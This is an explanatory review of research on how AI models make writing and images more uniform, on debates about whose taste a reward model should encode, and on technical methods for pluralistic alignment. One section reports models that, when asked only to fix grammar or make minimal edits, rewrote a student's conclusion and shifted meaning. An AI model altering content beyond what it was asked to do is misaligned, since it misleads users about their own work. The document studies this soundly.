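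De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs that people's ideas remained more alike after they stopped using AI, and that the effect occurs outside the lab. Both findings rest on small groups of studies. Most of the research was on text, so the average is a poor guide to fields such as music.

Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first idea one sees, may help explain why a group's writing becomes more uniform, but only if the ideas its members see are also alike. People anchored to very different ideas would still write different stories. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, stories by writers who received an AI idea resembled that idea about 5% more than unaided stories resembled a random AI idea on the same topic. The earlier comparisons of models with people suggest that the models' ideas are indeed alike. *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, a review of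 research on creativity, concludes that the evidence does not establish a single anchoring mechanism behind both individual fixation and the loss of variety across outputs.

### Writing before and after ChatGPT

In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) measured how varied writing outside the laboratory was before and after ChatGPT's release. The three-part study, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, draws on seven datasets and more than 880,000 texts.

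The first part follows three kinds of writing from 2018 to 2023 or 2024. The team measured each text's complexity using four measures of vocabulary and one of sentence structure. They tracked the variance of these measures from month to month to see how widely the texts differed from one another. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, average complexity rose while the variance fell.

The team used two tests to link the fall in variance to ChatGPT. One fitted a trend line that could jump or change slope when ChatGPT was released. The other, a Granger causality test, checked whether the share of AI-written texts in earlier months helped predict later changes in variance. The team estimated that share with Binoculars, a program that flags unusually predictable text.

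| Texts | Number | Immediate change at release | Later trend in variance | Did AI use predict the change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories on a Reddit forum | 318,490 | None clear | Downward | Yes |
| Local news on Patch.com | 379,583 | Sharp drop | Downward | No |
| Abstracts of computer science papers | 80,238 | None clear | Steeper decline | Yes |

The later decline is the most consistent result. Sourati and colleagues also describe a sharp drop when ChatGPT appeared, but only the local news showed one. The variance of the abstracts was already falling before then, and that older trend accounts for about a third of the later rate of decline. The Granger test for Reddit included AI use over the previous 20 months, but the data covered only 24 months after the release, which leaves little information from the period when people could use ChatGPT.

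The study's most quoted figure, a 21–50% fall in variance, comes from a separate test, not from these trends. In that test, three models rewrote 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT, following neutral instructions such as "Rephrase the following text". Variance is a squared measure, so the typical distance from the average fell by less, about 11–29%. In the main results, variance fell in 11 of 12 combinations of model, instruction and type of text. It rose by 23% when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts, though this increase was borderline statistically significant.

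These figures apply when a model rewrites every text. If only some writers use a model, or accept only some of its changes, the fall across a whole forum should be smaller.

### Clues about the author

People's writing carries faint clues about their age, politics and personality. To test whether these clues remain after a model rewrites the text, Sourati and colleagues used congressional speeches, student essays, Facebook posts and responses to news stories, all by people whose traits were known. They trained programs to predict the traits from the original texts, then ran the same programs on the rewritten versions.

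The programs' average score fell by about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. They had only a modest advantage over chance to begin with, so even a small drop can be a large share of it. The last column of the table shows how much of that advantage disappeared.

| Trait | Original texts | Rewritten texts | Chance | Advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% |
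| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 47% |
| Political party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |

The programs had never seen rewritten text, so they may have missed clues that had changed rather than disappeared. Sourati and colleagues therefore also looked for known links between traits and particular kinds of words. Many were no longer statistically significant after rewriting, but some had hardly weakened. For example, the correlation between extraversion and pronouns only fell from 0.064 to 0.055. Others weakened much more. In the original speeches, women used more negative emotion words than men (d = 0.25), and rewriting reduced this difference to 0.09.

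With rewritten texts, the programs also more often mistakenly judged the writer to be older, male, Democratic, more concerned with morality or less empathetic. Rewriting therefore seems to make different people's prose more like that of one kind of writer. Losing these clues is not always harmful, since it makes it harder for an employer to guess an applicant's age from a cover letter. But it would leave psychologists who study personality or mental health through people's writing with less evidence.

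### AI's favorite words in 34 languages

Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, studied individual words in online news. For each language, Juzek took up to 100,000 sentences from 2020 and 2021, cut each in half, and had GPT-4.1-mini complete it. Juzek then compared the model's endings with the real ones to find the words the model overused. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings but only 16 of the real ones. The model overused verbs with a similar meaning in 24 of the 34 languages.

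Juzek then checked how often the 20 most overused words in each language appeared in news from 2023 and 2024, compared with 2020 and 2021. They became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight, with an average increase of 15.1%. Comparison words, which the model used about as often as people did, became 4.5% less common. Results by language ranged from an 89% increase in Romanian to a 33% decrease in Persian.

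News writing is still far from the model's style. The English words became 25.5% more common. An increase of that size would raise "emphasize" from 16 to about 20 per 100,000 endings, compared with the model's 5,180. A rise in certain words also doesn't mean that texts have become more alike overall. Juzek makes this point about languages and cites a study of English news that found more AI-style vocabulary but no clear evidence of homogenization.

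### When a model edits an argument

Sourati and colleagues conclude that rewriting changes style but preserves meaning, because the embeddings of the original and rewritten texts were very similar. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) conclude in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* that rewriting changes meaning too. Embeddings mostly reflect a text's topic, so an essay can score as very similar to the original even after a model has softened its conclusion.

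Abdulhai and colleagues studied 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021 and revised after comments from an expert. They gave the same drafts and comments to three newer models. The students made small changes that moved the essays in different directions, whereas the models made larger changes that moved them in a common direction, even when asked only for minimal changes or better grammar.

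One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". When asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku rewrote this to say that the country was unready only "until we can implement them efficiently to truly reap their advantages". The edit turned doubt about the technology into support for adopting it later. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31–56%, which made the essays less personal.

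In a second experiment, 100 Americans each wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Abdulhai and colleagues randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o-mini, and 27 used it heavily. Essays that argued neither for nor against were 68.9% more common among heavy users than among people without access. Heavy users also said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were just as satisfied with them.

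The researchers did not assign heavy use at random, though. People with no strong opinion about money may have been happier to let a model write for them, which would explain some of the difference even if the model had no influence. The light users' essays were about as varied as those of people without access. This could mean that asking a model for facts or advice is harmless, or that people who use it sparingly would write distinctive essays anyway.

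Professional judgments may be changing too. Abdulhai and colleagues compared reviews of about 9,000 papers submitted to a leading machine learning conference, each with one review by a person and one that a detection program had classified as AI-generated. The AI-generated reviews gave slightly higher scores (4.43 against 4.13 on average). They commented on reproducibility more than twice as often, while the human reviewers were 58% more likely to criticize a lack of clarity. If this continues, authors may start writing papers to suit models instead of their colleagues. But some of these differences may come from the reviewers themselves, since those who use a model may, for example, have less time.

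### What caused the change?

The experiment with story ideas assigned access to AI at random, so the difference between the groups is good evidence that AI caused it. The trend studies have no comparable group of writers without access to ChatGPT, so anything else that changed after November 2022 could have affected their results, including who posts on a forum and what they write about. Juzek's news collection contains shuffled sentences with no record of where each came from, so a change in the mix of websites could make some words more common even if no journalist wrote differently.

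*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) compared more than 37,000 papers on language technology from the two years before and after ChatGPT's release. It also compared 3,000 passages written by people with versions that models had improved. Word use and style changed in broadly the same ways in both comparisons. This is good evidence that models are responsible for much of the change in these papers, although some researchers may have picked up the style from their reading.

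Even if ChatGPT caused a change in people's writing, its reward model may not be the reason. The people in these studies used finished products, whose output reflects the base model as well as later training by imitation and reward. Sourati and colleagues blame both the original training data and the preferences of a small group of annotators. Juzek suggests that preferences learned from mostly English feedback may spread to other languages. Abdulhai and colleagues suspect that training for human approval makes prose both more emotional and more analytical, because these qualities persuade people. None of the three tested these explanations.

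In an earlier experiment, Vishakh Padmakumar and He He had people write essays with either the base model GPT-3 or InstructGPT. Only InstructGPT made the essays significantly more alike. This suggests that post-training reduces diversity, but it doesn't show that the reward is responsible, because InstructGPT was also trained to imitate examples. Repeating the experiment with versions of Olmo from each stage of training would help separate the effects of imitation and reward.

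### Do people and cultures resist?

Nature's feature *Bland new world* (1 September 2026) is about whether AI is making everyone think the same. In *AI与人* ("AI and People"), an account of the feature in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, Liu Xia (刘霞, 2026) describes many of the studies behind the concern, including those by Sourati, Wenger and Agarwal. Another, of more than 400,000 scientific articles, found that authors published more after ChatGPT appeared, but their articles became more alike in content and style.

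Alberto Acerbi, a cognitive anthropologist at the University of Trento, makes a case for optimism in the same feature. He points out that globalization has reduced diversity by some broad measures, such as the number of languages, while new cultures have kept emerging on a smaller scale. Liu connects this resilience to people's desire to be distinctive, which grows stronger when they fear their writing will be mistaken for a machine's. Many now avoid words and sentence patterns that sound like AI.

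There is some evidence of this in scientific writing. Juzek cites research showing that AI words can become less common after they attract public attention, but other words that models favor have kept spreading. People can avoid "delve" once they hear it sounds like AI, but they are unlikely to notice that their sentences have become closer to average in complexity. Acerbi's argument also concerns change over decades, and new subcultures do not bring back a language or style that has disappeared.

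Users can also try to preserve their differences by including their cultural background or personal style in the prompt, which Liu says researchers recommend. This seems reasonable, but asking models to preserve a writer's cultural voice helped only a little in the earlier test of "professional" rewrites. De Rooij says a model can lead people away from their usual ideas as well as towards common ones.

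The strongest evidence against a general narrowing comes from images. *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI* found that, after the release of Stable Diffusion, creators who used AI contributed new ideas faster than those who did not. At first, when Midjourney was the main tool, a small group produced most of the new ideas, but the range of contributors widened once open models became available. Creators chose whether to use AI, so the more inventive ones may have adopted it sooner. Most works could also have become more alike even as a few people added new ideas.

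## Is a profession's judgment a fair standard for everyone?

Models that make writing and pictures more alike might still do more good than harm if they spread a better standard. Someone who thinks professionals have better taste could welcome such models for that reason. On some questions of craft, professionals do seem to notice things that other people miss, so replying that tastes differ isn't enough to answer this view.

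### The case for expert judges

The philosopher David Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) is the classic defense of expert taste. Hume accepts that beauty is a feeling in the person who looks or reads, but he argues that some qualities of a work reliably produce that feeling and that people differ in how well they detect them. He illustrates this with a story from *Don Quixote*, in which two men taste wine from a barrel and one notices a hint of leather, the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong.

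His argument has roughly four steps:

1. Some qualities tend to please or displease people everywhere.
2. Judging them well takes fine perception, practice, comparison with other works, good sense and freedom from prejudice.
3. Few people have all of these.
4. The joint verdict of those few is therefore "the true standard of taste and beauty".

The experiments with fiction partly support the second step, since writers with MFA training agreed about quality far more than lay readers did. Finding a key in the barrel proved Hume's wine tasters right, but a short story allows no such physical check. Hume instead looks at whether a work still pleases people after centuries and in other countries. If it does, it probably deserves its reputation. A developer who collects ratings this month can't apply that test.

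Hume's own verdicts show why a critic's judgment may not be a fair standard for everyone. He thought that ranking John Bunyan with Joseph Addison was as absurd as calling a molehill as high as Tenerife's peak. Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress* is now far better known than Addison's essays. Hume also wrote that even a crude painting would fill "a peasant or Indian" with admiration, which is hard to reconcile with his rule that critics must know the works admired in different ages and nations.

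Hume's argument does not justify a single style, even on its own terms. He allows for blameless differences in taste that come from temperament and from the customs of one's age and country. A reader might prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. He calls it "plainly an error in a critic" to approve of one style and condemn the rest. The three writers who edited the same paragraphs often agreed on the faults but repaired them differently, much as Hume would have expected. His argument therefore supports a profession's list of faults better than it supports the profession's favorite style. A reward model combines the two in one number, so a developer can't easily use the list without the style.

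It is also hard to select the judges Hume had in mind. The test for HPSv3's annotators measured only agreement with a panel of artists. If the artists had a common prejudice, a candidate who shared it was more likely to pass.

Another argument for a canon is that people can criticize it. Anyone can look up a rule such as "show, don't tell", point to great novels that break it and ask for an exception. The average of a million anonymous clicks contains no such rule, and neither does a reward model trained on professionals' choices, because the model learns only which output they picked. People can criticize published rubrics and annotator instructions as they can a canon, whether or not professionals wrote them.

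### Taste and schooling

In *Distinction*, the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu (1984) gives a less flattering explanation of fine perception. Using surveys of French people from the 1960s and 1970s, he found that taste in art varied with education and social origin. For example, people with more schooling were more likely to say that an ordinary subject such as cabbages could make a beautiful photograph. Taste in art was also correlated with preferences in food and sport. He concluded that taste helps make social differences look legitimate.

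The argument implies that because families and schools teach prestigious taste unequally, a reward model built on that taste favors people who already had advantages and equates their taste with quality. The premises are plausible, but they do not show that trained judges are wrong. Medical knowledge also depends on schooling, and patients still want doctors who have it. A critic would need evidence that professionals' preferences don't reflect anything other people would care about. Hume believed that many people enjoy a fine passage once someone points it out to them. Researchers could test this by asking lay readers to choose between passages, showing them the experts' reasons, and asking them to choose again.

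The literary scholar John Guillory drew a different lesson from Bourdieu's work in *Cultural Capital* (1993). He argued that unequal access to schooling is a deeper problem than which authors are on the reading list, because schooling determines who learns to read and write the prestigious language at all. In his view, a canon does not simply express a dominant group's values, and adding authors from other groups changes less than supporters hope.

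On this view, a model that writes polished prose might reduce inequality, because someone who never went to college can send a letter that sounds as if they had. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, the least creative writers gained the most from AI story ideas. But the advantage could shrink as more people get it, if employers and editors start looking for other signs of education. Guillory's point about reading lists also applies to annotators. Hiring them from more backgrounds would change the standard without giving users any say over it.

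### When a score stands in for taste

In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes what can go wrong when a simple measure replaces a richer value. A person whose values are subtle or still developing finds a simplified version of them in their surroundings, often a number, and lets it govern their decisions without adapting it to their own circumstances. Nguyen's first example is a couple who refused to go to the opera on vacation because it would not add enough steps to their Fitbits.

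Nguyen objects that people flourish when they can adjust their values in light of experience, but an institution's measure is hard to adjust because it has to mean the same thing to everyone who uses it. He does not object to getting values from other people. A friend taught him to appreciate jazz, and he then worked out for himself what moved him in it.

Guo and colleagues call a single aesthetic reward score a classic case of value capture. The description fits developers better than users, because users never see the score and so can't base their decisions on it as they might with a step count. Developers see the score, and Nguyen's account of value capture covers groups as well as individuals. A good example would be a team that set out to make beautiful pictures and now works mainly to climb a leaderboard.

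However, Nguyen does not count people as captured if they use a measure as a stand-in and keep checking it against what they care about. By that test, Schuhmann was not captured by the LAION predictor, since he chose a slightly less accurate version whose ranking he preferred. The researchers who later treated a score of 6.5 as the mark of high quality are a more likely case of capture. Warnings may not prevent capture. The committee behind the United Nations' Human Development Index published it with a long report on its limits, but governments still became invested in their rankings.

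Guo and colleagues propose that a tuned generator also aligns its users to the collective preference in its reward, a separate mechanism they call reversed alignment. This depends on three claims: that the reward encodes a collective preference, that the generator follows it even when users ask for something else, and that users who keep getting the conventional result come to accept it as correct. Their experiments support the first two claims for several models. They did not study how users' tastes change, so the third is still a conjecture. *The Message Hidden Within the Pattern* uses Nguyen's work to describe a similar "reverse alignment", in which people tacitly adopt machine-readable versions of their own values.

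The evidence for the third claim is indirect. Indian writers moved towards American style when they had autocomplete, and de Rooij and Biskjaer found signs that people's ideas stayed more alike after they stopped using AI. Both findings concern what people produced, and someone can accept a dull sentence to save time without coming to like it. A direct test would have people rate pictures before and after several weeks of using either a tuned generator or an untuned one. If reversed alignment occurs, ratings from people who used the tuned generator should move further towards the reward model's.

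### What a loss of variety costs

In the third chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that societies need "different experiments of living". One reason was that nobody knows in advance which ways of living are best, so people learn by trying different ones. Another was that people differ. He compared finding a way of living to finding a coat, which fits only if it is made to measure or the buyer has a whole warehouse to choose from. He also thought that people develop their judgment by making choices, and that individuality is part of well-being as well as a means to it.

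The first two reasons for valuing diversity depend on its results, so evidence could weaken them. If one style of story pleased every kind of reader and still left room for new styles, these reasons would give us little cause to regret losing the others. Someone who values diversity for itself would still see a loss in a world where every novel was excellent but written in the same style.

The two views also imply different remedies. A model that offers fifty varied drafts may satisfy someone who wants better results, but it does less to address Mill's concern about judgment if the user always takes the first one.

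Users' control over their work also matters, apart from diversity. Someone who asks for a blurred picture and gets a sharp one has lost some of that control, even if the world contains as many blurred pictures as before. A generator that picked a style at random would produce great variety but give its users no control over style.

A profession's standard can also affect the standing of a minority tradition. Traditions survive partly because people practice them and see others treat them as worth practicing. If an office worker in India asks for a more professional email and the tool removes "Kindly do the needful", the worker may reasonably conclude that the tool's makers consider the phrase a mistake. But more inclusion is not always the answer. Taylor and colleagues found that the highest-scoring web images came disproportionately from sites where independent artists and photographers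 share or sell their work. The artists had not consented, and models trained on their work could compete with them for jobs.

The philosopher Alice Helliwell gives a reason why the majority could lose out too. In *Aesthetic Value and the AI Alignment Problem* (2024), she argues that people should not want AI to align fully with human aesthetic values. She supports Martin Peterson's "moderate" view that AI should align with some human values but not all, partly because people can be wrong about what is good. In an interview on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast (*Alice Helliwell*), she and her hosts discuss Van Gogh's paintings and Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring*, both of which met with hostility before people came to admire them. A system that gave audiences in 1913 only what they already liked would not have produced Stravinsky's piece.

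Helliwell also thinks AI might create aesthetic qualities that people do not yet value. Her example is the weirdness of images with extra fingers or misplaced features. Some artists have sought out such images because a human painter would not make those mistakes.

Helliwell's argument does not show that any particular misalignment is worth having, since most art that people reject never becomes a classic. Misalignment could even reduce variety. Helliwell imagines a system that rates tiny changes as interesting and therefore keeps producing almost the same picture. The repeated lighthouse stories show a similar lack of variety, though probably for a different reason.

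She also sets an ethical limit with a thought experiment about restaurants where people eat in the dark to sharpen their other senses. An AI trying to improve on the idea might permanently damage people's sight. It is safer to conclude that models should be able to offer unfamiliar work that people are free to refuse.

### Academies, editors and schools

Professions enforced canons long before reward models existed. In 1863 the jury of the Paris Salon, France's official art exhibition, rejected so many works that Napoleon III let the artists show them in a separate exhibition. Édouard Manet's *Le Déjeuner sur l'herbe* hung there. The painters knew a jury had rejected their work, they still had their pictures, and the public could see them and disagree with the decision.

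The clearest difference between a reward and a jury or editor is that the reward acts before a picture exists, by changing which pictures a generator makes. Nobody can hang a rejected picture elsewhere, because none was made, and a user who gets a competent result has no sign that other kinds of picture have become unlikely. Schools are a closer comparison because they also shape work before it exists. But students usually know what their teachers wanted and can rebel against it later, and according to McGurl, writing programs eventually told students to find their own voices.

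Scale and speed are differences of degree, but they can change a whole field. Nguyen draws on the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder's study of the law school rankings in *US News and World Report*. Before the rankings, some schools emphasized academic research, others corporate law and others service to local communities, and applicants had to think about which they wanted. After the rankings appeared, schools that kept to unusual missions dropped in rank and lost donations and applicants, so most gave up those missions. The schools knew that the rankings were driving the change, but someone using an image generator may not know that it has a reward model.

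A reward model can also preserve the taste of one period. The contest votes behind the LAION predictor date from 2002 to 2012, and Taylor and colleagues report that LAION had released no new aesthetic model by January 2026. Academies change as members retire or change their minds, but a downloaded reward model keeps the same preferences until someone retrains or replaces it. Developers can do this quickly, as when HPSv3 followed HPSv2 after two years. Finding new annotators whose taste does not reflect years of looking at AI images may be harder. Without them, retraining could strengthen the old standard.

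Users can switch models, just as an author rejected by one editor can try another. Switching works better for images, where Krea, for example, has deliberately trained a model on its own team's taste. For text, Wenger and Kenett found that choosing models from different developers added hardly any variety. That lack of variety is a weakness of the current market, and training with rewards doesn't make it inevitable.

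### An average is also a standard

Replacing professionals with a crowd would not make a reward neutral, because someone would still have to decide who belongs to the crowd, what to ask them and how to count their answers. Li (2026) notes in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that alignment methods tend to treat preferences as concrete expressions of values, an assumption that philosophers increasingly question. For example, a person who clicks on the brighter of two pictures may value brightness or may have noticed that picture first.

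How a developer counts preferences can matter as much as whose preferences it collects. Suppose 800 annotators come from one community, where 60% prefer style A, and 200 come from another, where only 10% do. If every person counts equally, style A gets half the votes. If the two communities count equally, it gets 35%. With equal starting probabilities and β = 0.1, the formula for the optimum gives style A 50% of the output under the first rule and about 0.2% under the second. Both rules can be defended as fair, and a developer has to choose one.

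Letting everyone help set the standard would not solve this either. Nguyen calls it "value swamping" when people join a large group to define a shared value and the value loses its detail because they all have to agree on it. In a slightly fictionalized example from his university, humanities departments wanted to defend their subjects. He would have liked to push for creative work and varied intellectual interests, but the group settled on targets for the number of faculty and their racial diversity, which it could track for years. The members chose these targets themselves, but the targets still left out much of what they cared about.

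Taylor and colleagues argue that no single number can represent aesthetic quality, so researchers should give up on a universal measure of beauty. They should instead measure properties they can describe, such as photorealism, without assuming that more of a property is better. The AVA contest dataset already labels 14 photographic styles, including motion blur and long exposure. Measuring such properties would make a model's preferences easier to see and dispute. But a developer would still have to decide how realistic a picture should be when the user hasn't said. Companies also have little incentive to admit that different models suit different purposes, because each wants to present its own as the best.

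Another approach is to ask which standard suits the job. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes aligning AI systems with standards that suit their social roles and that all stakeholders should negotiate. An MFA canon could be a fair default for a tool that helps people apply to writing programs, since they have chosen to enter that world. Someone who asks a general assistant for a wedding poem has made no such choice, and a crowd's average taste may suit the couple no better. Either standard could guide a first draft, provided the assistant will write a quite different poem when asked.

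## Technical ways to keep several standards

A model can serve people with different standards by writing a quite different poem when asked, but there are other ways. Researchers use the term pluralistic alignment for training or designing a model to serve several legitimate standards instead of one average. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three versions. The differences are easiest to see with a single request, such as one for a poem to read at a funeral.

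### Three kinds of pluralism

Under Overton pluralism, the model presents all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public considers acceptable. A mourner who asks for a poem might get a religious one, a secular one and a funny one, which helps if they don't yet know what they want. However, someone has to decide which answers are reasonable. A single poem that tried to combine all three approaches would also probably be bad.

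Under steerable pluralism, the model faithfully adopts a perspective that someone specifies. If the mourner asks for an Irish keen, a lament traditionally sung over the body, people who know keening should recognize the result as a keen. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad categories can lead a model to stereotype the people it is supposed to represent.

Under distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 40% of a town's mourners would pick a religious poem, 40% of the model's poems are religious. This is useful for simulating a survey, but a devout widow who doesn't mention her faith has a 60% chance of getting a secular poem. For most creative requests, offering several drafts or reliably following the user's instructions is more useful than matching the population.

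### Candidates that differ

A model can learn different tastes only if its training data records them. PRISM, a dataset from 2024, contains 27,172 comparisons by 1,500 people of answers from 21 language models, and it keeps each person's choices separate instead of averaging them. Most of the comparisons come from conversations about values.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) found that recruiting varied annotators is not enough. It gives the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a response that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If a model nearly always gives secular comfort, the candidate responses will usually all be secular, and a religious annotator can't express a preference for a religious one. Likewise, if every candidate response follows one professional canon, a panel of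 professionals with varied tastes can only choose within it.

The team surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to see how far this happens. For everyday requests, participants chose among answers that differed on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from security to self-expression. The English answers of 21 models fell almost entirely at the secular and self-expressive ends, a range that covered only 41% of people's scores. Each person's score rests on roughly seven choices per scale, so chance explains some of the spread among people, but it would not put all 21 models on the same side.

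Raising a model's temperature setting, which makes it pick less probable tokens more often, did not reliably help. Having one model write all four candidates together, with the instruction to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values", was more effective. The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one answer that emphasized security rose from 30% to 53%.

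The team then fine-tuned Llama models to favor each end of the two scales, using PRISM's prompts. With PRISM's original candidates, the fine-tuned models expressed the intended value better than the untuned ones about half the time, no better than chance. With the more varied candidates, they did so about 70–90% of the time. A judge based on GPT-4o both chose the training answers and graded the results, so the models may have learned what GPT-4o labels as traditional values instead of the views of people who hold them. The figures also don't measure how well the models wrote.

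The same team used this method to produce candidates for Meta's Community Alignment dataset. The dataset has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, and 66% of them are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can see where tastes differ. Annotators also explained 44% of their choices, which preserves some of the reasons that a reward model doesn't normally receive.

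### Changing the objective

Even with good data, the usual objective can turn a mild preference into a near certainty. Slocum and colleagues change the step that does this. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the KL penalty's reward for variety its own weight, α, and uses β only to hold the model close to its starting distribution. The optimum becomes:

q(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(β/α) · exp(r(y)/α)

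The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Suppose 60% of annotators prefer style A, the model is equally likely to write either style before tuning, and β is 0.1. The tuned model writes A 98% of the time if α is also 0.1, 88% if α is 0.2, and 60% if α is 1.

The last setting matches the annotators' split but could harm the writing, and the formula suggests one reason. At α = 1, the starting probabilities are raised to the power 0.1. Unless the reward separates them, a garbled sentence that was ten billion times less probable than a fluent one becomes only ten times less probable. Slocum and colleagues offer a different explanation, which is that sharpening suppresses random errors.

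In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, quality fell at high settings, and intermediate settings worked best. The method still gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity than raising the temperature of a model tuned with direct preference optimization (DPO), on all nine combinations of three quality measures and three diversity measures. Some more refined sampling methods matched or beat it on three of the nine.

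Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, leave the DPO objective alone and change which pairs it trains on:

1. The model writes many answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. The answers near the top of the range of scores form one group, and those near the bottom form another.
3. The preferred answer is the rarest in the top group, and the rejected answer is the most common in the bottom group.

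The paper reports a 74.6% increase in "story diversity" over ordinary DPO, with a 6.4% drop in quality. These figures come from a task in which the model listed five words that could appear in a story with a given title. The gain was much smaller, though still worth the loss in quality, when another copy of the model turned the lists into one-paragraph stories. Those stories had about 15% more distinct words than with DPO at the same setting, and their quality score was about 2% lower.

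The quality score comes from a reward model, and an answer must score well before its rarity counts in its favor. If the reward model gives every keen a low score, this method will never choose one as the preferred answer, however rare. The method can therefore add variety within the reward model's standard more easily than add a different standard.

Other methods also change the tuning itself. Li and colleagues note that Chung and colleagues (2025) add terms to the DPO objective for deviation, or how much an answer differs from others to the same prompt. *CreativeInstruct* teaches a model to mark passages in which it should write more like its base model. Annotators found the results more creative than those of ordinary post-trained models in 70.3% of cases. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* trains the base model on varied creative writing before any reinforcement learning,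 because a reward can only reinforce what the model already produces.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Users who can't retrain a commercial model can still change what they ask it for. In *Verbalized Sampling*, the paper that proposed typicality bias, Zhang, Yu and colleagues recommend asking for five responses, each with its probability. The prompt tells the model to sample at random, either from the full range of possible responses or only from those with a probability below 0.10. They reason that a model gives the most typical answer to any request, which is one particular joke if the request is "tell me a joke" but a varied set if the request is for a range of jokes.

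For example, the team asked for stories beginning "Without a goodbye". In all three published examples from an ordinary prompt, a woman named Elara vanishes and her side of the bed is cold. With the new prompt, a friend moves to Patagonia in one story, the last star goes out in another, and a DJ collapses mid-song in a third.

In creative writing, the method raised an embedding-based measure of diversity to 1.6 to 2.1 times its usual level. People also rated how different pairs of outputs were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

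| Task | One answer per request | A plain list | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, almost all the gain came from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that adding probabilities did no better, and sometimes worse, than just asking for all the answers. With 100 answers per question, GPT-4o covered 87.2% of the possible answers with probabilities and 92.8% without. When the instruction was in the system prompt, which developers use to set a model's general behavior, the figures were 77.6% and 76.3%. These were simple questions with many short answers, so probabilities may still help with poems and stories, as the human ratings suggest.

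Average poem quality stayed about the same, but both kinds of list lowered quality for smaller models. The user also has to read five drafts instead of one.

The base model of Tülu 3, which has 70 billion parameters, scored 45.4% for the diversity of its poems. After DPO, the score was 10.8% with an ordinary prompt and about 30% with a Verbalized Sampling prompt. Much of the variety that seemed to have disappeared could therefore be recovered by changing the prompt.

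### A separate target for each tradition

Developers could also train a separate reward model for each tradition and select one based on the user's choice or the context. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists personalized reward models among the ways to achieve steerable pluralism, along with Group Preference Optimization, which adapts a model to a group using little information about it. Krea did a simple version of this when it tuned an image generator to its own team's taste.

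Separate reward models keep one community's preferences from overriding another's, but sharpening still happens within each community. In the earlier example, 60% of a larger community and 10% of a smaller one preferred style A. With a reward model for each and β = 0.1, the larger community gets style A about 98% of the time and the smaller one almost never gets it. The 40% of the larger community who prefer style B are no better off than before.

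Scarce expert data is another limit. The reward models that Christian and colleagues trained kept traces of their base models even after tens of thousands of comparisons. Splitting the Community Alignment dataset equally among ten traditions would give each about 23,000 comparisons, so a reward model for a small tradition might reflect its base model as much as its experts.

Modular Pluralism, a system from 2024, combines a general model with models trained for particular communities. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this system needs another model to merge the answers, and trains one small model to give several perspectives by itself. Merging makes sense for a question about ethics, but merged poems might well have the blandness that Krea's team blamed on mixed tastes.

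Dierking and colleagues propose keeping one reward but fixing how often each perspective should appear. In training, a language model judges which perspective each answer expresses, and a penalty grows as the shares move away from the developer's target. At the optimum, each perspective's share is proportional to:

(share under ordinary RLHF)^(1−w) × (target share)^w

The weight w ranges from 0, where the target has no effect, to 1, where the output matches the target exactly. If ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) would make 98% of funeral poems secular and the target is 50%, a weight of 0.5 lowers the secular share to 87.5%. In a preliminary test on questions about values, the method moved answers about one value closer to their target while a reward pushed answers about another value to one side.

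The proof also shows that this method does not change the relative probabilities of answers within each perspective. Half the poems could be religious, for example, and those religious poems could still be nearly identical. Diverse Preference Optimization has roughly the opposite weakness, so a developer who wants several traditions and variety within each would need both kinds of correction.

### Can users simply ask for something else?

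There would be much less need to change the training if users could get whatever they wanted by asking. The evidence on this is mixed. Olmo 2 could write in African American Language when asked, but requests for original metaphors barely increased the number of different ideas. *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models* makes the related criticism that some methods for increasing diversity offer the same type of "creativity" to everyone who asks similar questions. Asking for a specific style seems to work better than asking for something new, but the user has to know that the style exists.

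Dierking and colleagues trained models to favor one side of questions about values and found that, after enough training, even a clear request can fail to steer them. This happened with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), RLHF and DPO, and the effect grew with longer training or a weaker KL penalty.

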